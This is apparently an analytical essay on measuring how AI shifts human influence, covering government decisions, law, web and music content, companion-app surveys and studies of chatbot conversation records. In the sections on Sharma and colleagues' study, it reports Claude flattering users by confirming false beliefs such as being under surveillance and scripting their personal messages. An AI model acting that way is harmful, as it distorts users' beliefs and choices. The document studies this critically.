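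A better test is to show decision-makers some of the options the AI left out. The planning board could compare the site it chose with ten drawn at random from the 97 the AI rejected. If the members prefer one of those ten, the shortlist kept them from choosing a site they like better. If they don't, the result is less conclusive, because they might still prefer about a quarter of the rejected sites. The board could also have its own staff draw up a second shortlist without seeing the first, which takes more work but is more likely to find the best of the sites the AI left out.

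### Advice without a vote

Most officials who use AI read its advice and sign the decision themselves, rather than sharing a vote with it or choosing from its shortlist on a formal ballot. In the coalition model, the only minimal coalition then consists of the official alone, as it did before AI.

US federal hiring is a good test case. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told departments that AI which evaluates job applicants is generally not high-impact. It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting the AI's result, that result is generally not the principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that an AI system can summarise candidates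 and recommend some, which obviously affects who gets the job, and still not be subject to the safeguards for high-impact AI.

OPM adds that the official's own review has to justify the decision, so having a person involved is not enough. This standard is reasonable, but the inventory doesn't show whether officials meet it. Reading 200 applications at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours. An official who reads only the ten that the AI recommends may review them carefully and still learn nothing about the other 190.

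An agency could measure how much the AI's advice sways officials by testing them on old applications, so that no real applicant is affected. It would show officials the same files with the AI's recommendation randomly kept, reversed or removed. Suppose officials shortlist 50% of candidates when they see no advice, 65% when the AI recommends the candidate and 30% when it advises against. Changing the recommendation from negative to positive then raises the shortlisting rate by 35 percentage points. Some effect is sensible if the AI's advice reflects things that officials overlook, so the agency should also compare the effect of good advice with that of advice it knows to be wrong. If both sway officials equally, their review does little to catch the AI's errors.

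Boudreaux suggests measuring how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate has the same weakness as the approval rate for AI-written code, because it depends on how often the AI is wrong. It also misses agenda control, since people can't override a recommendation in favour of an option they never saw. The range of decisions is easier to track, because agencies usually have to authorise a new use in writing. Counting speeches or official letters that AI drafted would be less useful, as a minister may settle the policy and leave only the wording to AI.

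Researchers will often be unable to reconstruct years later how AI advice influenced a government decision. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. Prompts and answers that employees keep only for their own convenience usually don't count. Material that officials rely on in a decision is more likely to count, but agencies may destroy some of it once a later document replaces it. Answers that stay on a company's platform are not necessarily records. A researcher who wants to know what advice an official got from a chatbot about two rival bidders may find only the official's final memo. Agencies that want to study this influence would have to keep the advice for at least a random sample of decisions.

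Officials who neither vote nor advise can also have influence, because they carry out orders. One could apply the coalition idea to them by counting how many people must cooperate before a decision takes effect. If a benefits office once needed 200 caseworkers to stop payments to 10,000 people, a few dozen who thought the order unlawful could have slowed it down and attracted attention. If the office now needs only one manager and a computer system, that check is gone, even though parliament votes as it did before. This count would be easier to collect than most measures, since agencies already know who works on each procedure.

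### Whether people can follow the law

Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking the complexity of legislation, which researchers can measure by length, number of cross-references or sentence structure.

Laws were already growing longer and more cross-referenced before chatbots appeared. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, analysed the federal statutes of the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. Both sets of statutes grew considerably larger and more densely connected, mainly because the welfare state expanded, along with the tax rules that fund it.

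An analyst would have to show that further growth exceeded the old trend before attributing it to AI. Suppose a country's statutes were growing in length by 2% a year and AI raised that to 3%. After five years, they would be about 16% longer instead of 10%. A single large tax reform or a change of government could produce the same difference.

Testing legislators' understanding directly would be more informative. Researchers could give them a bill shortly before the vote and ask what it would do in ten specific cases, first without AI and then with it. Legislators who get four right alone and eight with AI understand the bill but depend on AI to do so, while those who get four right both times are about to vote on something they don't understand. Repeating the test every year with bills of similar length would track changes over time while reducing the effect of the law's growth.

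### Whether policy follows public opinion

If people have political influence, what they want should affect what the government does. Gilens and Page (2014) tried to measure this in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, using 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. They checked whether each change happened within four years. Once they accounted for the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, the views of the average citizen had almost no effect of their own.

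Other political scientists dispute how much this proves. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. When two groups want nearly the same things, it is very hard to tell which one the government is responding to.

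On either reading, responsiveness is hard to use for detecting the effects of AI. Lobbying, campaign money, party polarisation and rules that favour the status quo all weakened the link between opinion and policy long before chatbots. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. If the average citizen's independent effect was already close to zero, it has little room to fall. The measure could also improve for a bad reason, if AI persuaded the public to want what the government had already planned.

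The measure is slow as well. Researchers must wait four years for each outcome, so a series for 2026 would be complete in 2030. The 185 disagreements occurred over 22 years, or about eight a year. To be reasonably sure of detecting a fall in the middle group's success rate from 47% to 37%, researchers would need about 380 disagreements before the change and 380 after it, which would take about 45 years each. City councils could supply far more decisions much faster. Cities also adopt AI at different times, so researchers could compare those that already use it to prepare decisions with similar ones that don't yet.

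## Measuring AI's part in writing, art and companionship

What people want from their governments depends partly on what they read, hear and talk about, so a loss of human influence over culture could spread to politics. Kulveit and colleagues proposed cultural measures that include AI's share of widely consumed content and people's relationships with AI. Researchers can now estimate how much text and music AI produces, but know much less about how much of it reaches an audience.

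### Flagging single documents

Many estimates use a *classifier*, a program that scores each document for signs of AI writing and flags it if the score passes a cut-off. It wrongly flags some human texts (false positives) and misses some AI texts, so the share it flags differs from the share that AI wrote. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

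The detection rate is the share of AI texts that the classifier flags. If the classifier flags 14% of all pages, detects 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share of AI pages is (14 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 12%. If the false positive rate is really 10%, the true share is (14 − 10)/(80 − 10), or about 6%, so a five-point mistake in that rate roughly halves the estimate. The same mistake matters much less when AI text is common. With 60% of pages flagged, it moves the estimate only from 73% to 71%.

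Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen adjustment. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied it to a word-choice estimator of AI use in computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. To find the false positive rate, they ran the estimator on papers from 2020 to 2022, nearly all written before ChatGPT. It attributed 13.1% of the review papers to AI, but 1.9% of the others. Without a separate correction for each group, AI use would have seemed more common in review papers even if all authors had used it equally.

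Error rates measured on a standard test set can also be badly wrong for real documents. Visokay, Pan and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They set a free classifier, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of the human texts in a test set as AI-generated. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them.

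The detection rate is harder to establish, because nobody has a large sample of ordinary web pages known to be written by AI. Visokay and colleagues had to rely on test sets, in which Open Pangram caught between 66% and 100% of English AI texts but only 36% of those in other languages. They left out texts similar to Open Pangram's training data, which it detects unusually well. Including them would have lowered the estimated share of AI pages by about a fifth. They also ran a second classifier on the English pages, but they estimate that it flagged AI pages hardly more often than human ones, so the results depend mainly on Open Pangram.

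### Counting words

Other researchers look for words that suddenly became common across a whole body of text. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) uses 379 such words, including "delves", "potential" and "these". It extends each word's 2018–2022 trend to estimate how many papers would have contained the word without AI.

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, where 33% was expected. If AI had put the word into every abstract it worked on, it would have worked on (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 25% of all abstracts. Since AI doesn't always use the word, the true share must be higher. This is the classifier formula again, with 33% as the false positive rate and 100% as the highest possible detection rate. To get closer to the true share, Holzwarth and colleagues count papers that contain at least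 one word from a large group. Nearly every AI-edited paper contains one, so the detection rate is close to 100%.

By this method, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help in December 2025. Earlier figures were far lower. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) put the share at 10% or more of 2024 abstracts, a lower bound that readers can easily mistake for a best estimate. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, put it at over 10% of all papers published in 2024. Holzwarth and colleagues now estimate 31% of biomedical abstracts and 52% of full papers for 2024.

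The 89% figure is also easy to misread, because a paper counts even if AI polished only one paragraph. If authors used AI on one paragraph in five, chosen at random, 89% of ten-paragraph papers would contain at least one such paragraph. Holzwarth and colleagues checked random 255-word passages and found signs of AI in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

Estimates of AI use based on word counts assume that people's own vocabulary would have followed its old trend. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites the objection that changes in vocabulary are not a calibrated measure of AI use. If people had picked up "these" from AI and now used it in 37% of the abstracts they wrote alone, the estimated minimum share of abstracts involving AI would be 21% instead of 25%. Writers who deliberately avoid words common in AI text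 make the estimate too low.

A fixed list of words can also go out of date. The Pew Research Center found about 26 AI-typical words per 10,000 in web pages published since ChatGPT's release, both in early 2024 and in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of .com pages that its classifier flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and em dashes became twice as common.

### The latest estimates

The Pew figures come from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only English articles and sorts them by publication date. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers official and business texts, and compares word patterns in press releases with those in texts known to be written by humans or AI.

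| Text | AI's share | Sample and method |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% of pages | 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026; classifiers with error correction (Visokay and colleagues) |
| US government (.gov) pages, August 2026 | 5.8% of pages | Same |
| English web pages, July 2026 | 10% of pages | 10,000 pages; one classifier, no correction (Bestvater and colleagues) |
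| New English articles, early 2026 | 50% of articles | 55,400 articles from 2020 to 2026; average of three classifiers (Graphite) |
| Biomedical papers, December 2025 | 89% show some sign | 1.2 million papers from 2017 to 2025; word counts (Holzwarth and colleagues) |
| Computer science papers other than reviews, 2025 | 19% or 23% of papers | Titles and abstracts; word-based estimator or classifier (Elazar and Antoniak) |
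| Company press releases, late 2024 | Up to 24% of text | About 537,000 releases; word patterns |
| UN press releases, late 2024 | Nearly 14% of text | About 16,000 releases; word patterns |

Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues used the same classifier on the same archive, but Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages, about three times Pew's 10%. Correcting Pew's figure for a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 73% raises it only to 12.5%. Pew's version of the classifier would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages for the corrected figure to reach 32.8%. Some of the difference probably comes from the cut-off. Pew reports that its version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so it is stricter and presumably misses more AI pages. Visokay and colleagues also exclude pages with under 500 characters of text, and they find AI about twice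 as often on long pages as on short ones. The level of AI text is therefore uncertain by about a factor of three, but both teams find that it is spreading and that it is much rarer on government and university sites than on .com sites.

Graphite's figure is higher partly because it covers only new articles. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while AI's share of all web pages has kept rising. A steady share of new pages can still raise the share of all pages. If a site with 100 human-written pages adds 20 a year, half of them written by AI, AI's share of the site goes from zero to 8%, 14% and 19% over three years. But the yearly increase shrinks in this example, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that the actual increase grew from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1 after January 2025. This may be because people are publishing faster, using AI for pages that aren't articles, such as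 those of shops and small firms, or rewriting old pages with it.

These web figures leave out most social media. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates that AI wrote about 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024, and that AI pictures made up under 0.5% of image posts in late 2023. Both estimates are too old to describe what people see now.

Parliamentary speeches would suit word counts well, because the official record is complete and names every speaker. Researchers could compare each member's speeches before and after ChatGPT's release, so that they don't mistake turnover for a change in how members speak. About half of British MPs, for instance, were new after the 2024 election. Researchers still couldn't tell from the record whether AI drafted a speech or the member had picked up AI's phrases.

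### What people read and hear

If AI writes half of all articles but people read each of them a tenth as often as a human one, AI accounts for about 9% of reading. Some evidence suggests that people do read AI articles less. According to eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans*, Graphite found that people had written 86% of the top-ranking pages in Google searches. Links are only a rough guide to readership, but Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text appears on 11.6% of pages from the sites that other important sites link to most, compared with 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of dog walkers and roofing firms.

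People also read AI text that no archive of web pages contains. In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). Google can show a new summary for each search, so a count of web pages could stay flat while people switched from reading pages to reading summaries. Browsing records from volunteers would be a better source if researchers also recorded what was on the screen.

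The gap between production and audience is clearest in music, because the streaming service Deezer runs its own AI detector on every upload. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* cites Deezer figures showing that fully AI-generated tracks rose from 30,000 a day in September 2025 to 60,000 in January 2026, and reached 44% of uploads by April. By July, about 90,000 were arriving each day (RTL, *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour*, 2026), and they made up more than half of uploads (Belfiore, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, 2026).

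In April these tracks received only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer judged about 85% of those fraudulent, usually because bots had played the tracks to collect royalties. Genuine listening to AI music was therefore under 0.5% of all streams. This figure is low partly because Deezer has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), so it doesn't show what people would hear on a service that recommended them. The upload figure doesn't show how many musicians use AI either, since one account can submit thousands of tracks and the detector's totals leave out songs that a person made with some AI help.

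In November 2026 Deezer published a figure that seems to point the other way. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users don't think they have any fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data show that 57% of people do. A single track is enough to count, so even a low false positive rate could inflate the 57%. If the detector wrongly flagged one human song in a thousand, at random, 39% of people with 500 human songs and no AI music would appear to have some. Deezer says that it filters out 99.9% of AI music, but that is the detection rate, not the false positive rate. Interpreting the 57% requires the false positive rate and the share of listening time that the AI tracks take up.

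### Friends and partners

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for company range from 8% to 35%, depending largely on the wording. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". Its broad definition, in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), covers romantic chat and companionship for the lonely, but also using a chatbot for amusement or for advice on personal matters. According to Shimabukuro (2026), only 31% of these users consider the chatbot a friend, which is about 8% of online adults.

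Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) asked 1,000 adults whether they had ever used one. Two commercial surveys asked about romance and sex. A Texas counselling service ran the first on SurveyMonkey, and Gizmodo reports doubts about it. Talker Research carried out the second.

| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Using a chatbot for social, emotional or personal purposes | 27% of online adults |
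| Considering a chatbot a friend | About 8% of online adults |
| Ever having used an AI companion app | 35% |
| Using such apps frequently | 8% |
| Having had a romantic relationship with an AI companion | Nearly 30% |
| Having been turned on by a conversation with AI | 12% |

The 30% who reported a romance with an AI is probably much too high, because it is more than twice the share who said they had ever been aroused by one. The 35% for companion apps is also doubtful, because many of Verasight's respondents may have counted ChatGPT as a companion app. In Elon's survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, but only 8% of them, or about 2% of online adults, had used Character.AI, an app built for companionship. Also, 10% of Verasight's respondents had used a companion app only once.

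A regular survey would do better to ask first which products people used in the past week and what they talked about, and then what the chatbot means to them. Answers to the first two questions should change less as words like "companion" come into fashion. The Elon survey also asked about something closer to dependence, and 38% of companion users (about 10% of online adults) said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI. People often mispredict such feelings, so it would be worth asking users again after a long outage.

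### Whether the author still decides

A high share of AI text does not necessarily mean that people have lost influence, since authors may use AI only for the wording. In 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 72% of biomedical papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers, compared with 37% of those from mainly English-speaking countries. AI may even give some authors more influence. For example, a Korean scientist who has AI correct a paper's English may reach readers who would otherwise have given up on it. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), based on 69,209 papers in health informatics, concludes that AI-assisted writing is not simply a marker of lower-quality scholarship.

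Researchers could test directly whether a draft still carries its writer's meaning. They would ask people to list ten points they want to make, then randomly assign half of the people to write with AI. Readers who haven't seen the lists would write down what each text argues. If they recover seven of the ten points from unaided texts and nine from AI-assisted ones, AI has helped the writers get their views across. The researchers would also ask the writers whether they had noticed any arguments that readers found but that weren't on the list. Each argument a writer hadn't noticed is a small loss of influence that classifiers and word counts can't detect.

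Influence also depends on how the people who receive the text respond to it. By late 2024, AI had helped write roughly 18% of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies, according to *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. A well-written complaint may get more attention than a clumsy one, until most complaints are well written and officials stop treating good writing as a sign of a serious case. An agency could test this by comparing refund rates for complaints with and without signs of AI use that involve similar problems and amounts.

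### Whether people are starting to sound alike

Texts may become more similar even if each author gets what they want from AI. Before 2023, the words that Holzwarth and colleagues track were much rarer in papers from countries without a native English-speaking majority. By 2025 they were almost equally common everywhere. These words were chosen because AI overuses them, however, so the rest of the vocabulary may have changed much less. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) uses a broader test by checking whether a writer's native language is still detectable after AI has revised the text. It argues that AI steers non-native writers towards American English because so much of its training text is American.

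*Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) describes a way to measure conformity in millions of arXiv abstracts. Researchers list the most common words each year and count how many are new to the list. If writers copied words from one another at random, this turnover would grow with the length of the list raised to the power 0.86, so a list twice as long would have about 1.8 times as many new words. A higher exponent suggests that writers favour popular words, and a lower one that they favour new ones. The measure could mislead in the first years of AI use, because thousands of writers adopting the same new words would increase turnover even as their writing became more alike.

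Similar wording doesn't imply similar opinions. To measure the range of views, researchers could put the same question to two groups, one with AI and one without, and calculate how often two people from the same group give the same answer. Suppose people working alone split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four proposals for reducing traffic in their city. Two of them chosen at random will agree 30% of the time. If people with AI split 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, two of them will agree about 53% of the time. Each person with AI may offer a better proposal than they would have alone, but the city council hears a narrower range of ideas.

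AI may also influence how people speak when they aren't using it. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) finds that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous", have become more common in spontaneous speech. These words don't refer to AI or to any event in the news, which makes other explanations less likely. A supporting experiment found that people picked up words from chatting with an AI, but it tested them in a single session after a brief distraction, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. People who adopt these words haven't necessarily changed their opinions. To test whether AI changes opinions too, researchers would have to record people's views before they start using a chatbot and see whether those views move towards its answers over the following months.

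## Finding lost judgement in conversations with chatbots

Chatbots may also influence what people believe and decide in their private lives. Two studies have looked for signs of this in conversation records. The larger, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used Claude to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

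### What counts as disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. A chatbot might convince the resident that the land is only scrub, or lead them to put economic needs first when they care more about the forest. Or the resident might understand and value the forest, but submit an AI-drafted comment that misstates their position.

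Situational empowerment is a narrower idea than human influence. A prisoner who understands their situation and acts on their own values is situationally empowered, even though they can change very little. A president has enormous influence but is situationally disempowered when acting on a conspiracy theory.

Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams pass on the AI's judgements in place of their own, important work could drift away from human values even while everyone still has a job.

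Applying the definition requires knowing what a person values, which is rarely clear from a transcript. The study therefore measures *disempowerment potential*, meaning signs in a conversation that the AI could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls which drugs patients can get and much of what they know about their own health. The potential for harm is always there, but actual harm depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, a high rating identifies a risky kind of conversation, but the user may not have been harmed.

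### How Claude rated the conversations

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 110,000 conversations (7%) remained. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales cover the potential to distort beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four cover *amplifying factors*, which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely.

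For beliefs, the rating is mild if Claude fails to correct a wrong statistic and severe if it confirms a delusion. For actions, the rating is mild if the user asks whether to send an email now or tomorrow and severe if they hand over decisions across many parts of life. Only actions that involve the user's values count, so a conversation gets a mild rating if a student submits an ethics paper that Claude wrote, but a science paper gets none. The study would also miss an engineer who approves code unread, because the screening removes purely technical work.

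Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability (the user is in distress or crisis) | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
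| Attachment (the user treats the AI as a close friend or partner) | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (the user struggles to function without the AI) | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection (the user places the AI above themselves) | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Rates vary greatly by topic. Claude found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software development. Software accounts for about 40% of conversations, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many people use the chat service for coding. If half of those conversations moved to Claude Code, the overall rate would rise by about a quarter, even if people discussed their private lives in the same way.

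To study the flagged conversations without reading them, Sharma and colleagues had Claude describe each one, a program group similar descriptions, and a model summarise each group. When Claude distorted users' beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing too readily, for example by telling users they were right that they were under surveillance. It rarely invented facts. The most common problem with actions was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote messages to partners or relatives that users appeared to send unchanged. Users typically asked for these judgements and scripts and seldom objected to them.

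The researchers also used Claude to look for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. The study calls this *actualised* disempowerment. Claude found signs of it for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for value judgements in none. The first two rates are about a tenth and a fiftieth of the rates of moderate or severe potential of the same type. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. This is likely if Claude raises few false alarms, but they tested this part of the system on only a handful of real examples, none of which involved value judgements.

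### What the human check proves

One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude's ratings matched theirs exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and were within one severity level in 96%.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the scale has only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild", without reading anything, would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", and would score 90% if a tenth of the human ratings were severe.

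The study's best-known figure, 0.076%, also depends on the boundary between moderate and severe, and mistaking one for the other still counts as being within one level. Suppose 400 of every 100,000 conversations have moderate reality distortion potential and Claude rates one in ten of them severe. Those 40 conversations would make up more than half of the 76 that Claude rated severe.

Larger mistakes matter too, because severe cases are rare. About 7,350 of every 100,000 conversations pass the screening. If Claude wrongly rated 1% of them as severe, it would report about 74 severe cases even if there were none. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%. The screening also misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it removed about 12% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe potential.

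For the human check, Sharma and colleagues deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, which are probably harder to rate than ordinary ones. But there was only one human rater, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. Severe authority projection is also more than twice as common as moderate, which is odd for a scale that is supposed to run from common to rare. One reason may be that Claude flagged many conversations in which the user made the AI call *them* "Master", the reverse of what the scale measures.

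The comparison between topics is much more reliable than the rates themselves, because only errors that differed greatly between topics could produce a gap between 8% and under 1%. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential generally rises with each of the four amplifying factors. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the same model rated both the potential and the factors from the same transcript. A single remark such as "you know better than me" may raise the scores for both authority projection and value judgement distortion.

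### A rise in the feedback data

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using over 500,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. The same model labelled the conversations from every month, so the trend isn't affected by the change of labeller that complicates Anthropic's automation figures.

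The rise may still reflect who gives feedback and what they choose to rate. As models improve, users have fewer failures to complain about, so other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample. Published approval rates suggest how large this effect could be. Thumbs up made up 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 and 83.7% a year later. Suppose 1,000 ratings at the start include 30 flagged conversations. If the only change were fewer complaints about ordinary failures, about 904 ratings would remain and the flagged share would rise from 3% to 3.3%, so this effect alone can explain only a small rise.

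A change in who gives feedback could explain more. Suppose 5% of raters use Claude mainly for emotional support, and 20% of their conversations are flagged, compared with 2% of everyone else's. Overall, 2.9% of conversations are flagged. If the first group grows to 10% of raters, the overall share rises to 3.8%, even though the rate within each group stays the same.

Sharma and colleagues found that the share of flagged conversations also rose within the six riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation. But the mix of people within each topic could also have changed. The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 in May 2025, but it built up over several months, and a change in the models' behaviour alone should have shown up at once.

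Anthropic could settle much of this by rating a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and keeping only the scores. The results would then not depend on which users click the thumb buttons, although the sample would have to be large to show changes in such rare ratings.

### Why approval is a poor guide

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. People who believe something false generally don't know it is false, so they have no reason to complain. Approval was well below average where Claude found actualised distortion of actions or value judgements, but this is partly circular, because expressions of regret are among the signs Claude looked for.

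A company that trained its AI only to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse. To test this, Sharma and colleagues examined a *preference model*, which scores possible answers during training so that the AI learns to give the kind people prefer. They used 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering. Such training might not cause the problem, but it doesn't seem to remove it.

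### Asking an oracle

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studies how people phrase personal questions to chatbots. It counts a question as *oracle use* if the person asks the AI for a verdict, a decision or finished text, and as non-oracle use if they ask for help working something out.

| Task | Oracle use | Non-oracle use |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Is she upset with me? | What else could her message mean? |
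| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | Plan my evening | Give me some options for this evening |
| Writing | Write to my professor asking for more time | Make my draft shorter |

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted each prompt into one of these eight types or "none". Two experts checked 219 examples, and each agreed with the model in over 70% of cases, where random guessing would give 11%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for lucky guesses, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here that is (0.70 − 0.11)/(1 − 0.11), or about 0.66. The experts agreed with each other about as well (0.67), so much of the disagreement comes from the categories being hard to apply.

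Cheng and colleagues first analysed about 68,000 public prompts. Most came from WildChat, which outside researchers had practised on before studying Claude's traffic, and the rest came from a smaller set gathered in 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts and 38% of the newer ones fitted any of the eight types. Of the prompts that did fit, over 90% of those about understanding people or judging right and wrong were oracle use, compared with roughly half of those about choosing or writing.

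In WildChat, requests to interpret people and to judge right and wrong grew over time as a share of personal questions, while requests for options shrank. When Cheng and colleagues measured each type as a share of all prompts, only the rise in requests for interpretation remained statistically significant.

They then asked people to donate their chat histories. Of 932 people who started the survey, 139 regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had more than 50 past conversations, and 52 of those completed the study. Those 52 people contributed about 140,000 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The donation tool analysed each history and sent the researchers only the labels, not the conversations.

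Oracle use rose over the period, with a correlation of 0.80 between its share and time. The correlation measures how steadily the share rose, not by how much. Even a rise from 40.0% to 41.5% would have a correlation of 1 if it happened in equal steps.

Like Anthropic's user survey, the study leaves out people who tried a chatbot and gave it up, which may exaggerate the rise. A better design would recruit people when they start using a chatbot and follow them even if they stop.

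### Habits that people don't notice

Before seeing their results, donors said which of the eight types of request they made most often. Only 12 of the 52 answered correctly; random guessing would produce six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to decide for them fourth, but it was the most common type. They ranked asking for considerations on both sides second, but it was second to last.

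Surveys that ask people how they use chatbots may therefore understate how often they hand over decisions. Some of the gap could come from the labels, since donors and the AI judge may draw the line between "plan my evening" and "give me some options" in different places. But labelling errors alone would not obviously make people appear to overestimate the more flattering uses and underestimate the less flattering ones.

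In their written comments, 35 donors expressed surprise at the results. One had not expected to be asking the AI what to think or do 66% of the time. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, but people also tend to accept horoscopes as accurate, so donors might have accepted a wrong analysis too. Cheng and colleagues reduced this risk by showing donors examples of their own prompts. They could test for it by giving some donors a report with two of the figures swapped and counting how many object.

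People also ask each other for verdicts. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 participants each discussed a real decision with either an AI or what they believed was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20% of messages to the AI and 11% of messages to the supposed human. The supposed human was also an AI, playing a role, so its style of conversation may explain some of the difference. The 11% is still a useful baseline, because many oracle requests to chatbots are ones people would otherwise have made to a friend.

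The AI's behaviour also affects how often people make oracle requests. Cheng and colleagues analysed an earlier three-week study in which 1,015 people were randomly assigned to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the third. The difference is small, but the random assignment makes it better evidence of a cause than any of the trends over time.

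### What a transcript leaves out

A single transcript doesn't show how often the same person has such conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations a week, and 0.076% of the conversations have severe reality distortion potential. That is about 395 a year. If they fall at random, about a third of the users will have at least one. If they all involve the same ten people, each will have one about every nine days. The first case suggests that many people occasionally get a bad answer, and the second that a few people are in serious trouble. Researchers can tell the two cases apart using donated histories, which link each person's conversations.

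Neither kind of record shows what people did next. Someone who asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship may send it, rewrite it or delete it, and may ask friends and family before deciding. Cheng and colleagues therefore describe their categories as measuring how people ask, not what they do with the answers.

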